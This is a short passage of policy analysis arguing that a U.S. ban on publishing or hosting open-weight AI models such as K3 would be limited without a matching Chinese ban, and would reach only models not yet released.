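A U.S. ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting K3 and American developers from publishing models like gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open. But Moonshot could keep publishing from Beijing, and people who already had K3 could keep running it privately. A ban would therefore work best if China adopted a similar one, and even then only for models not yet released.
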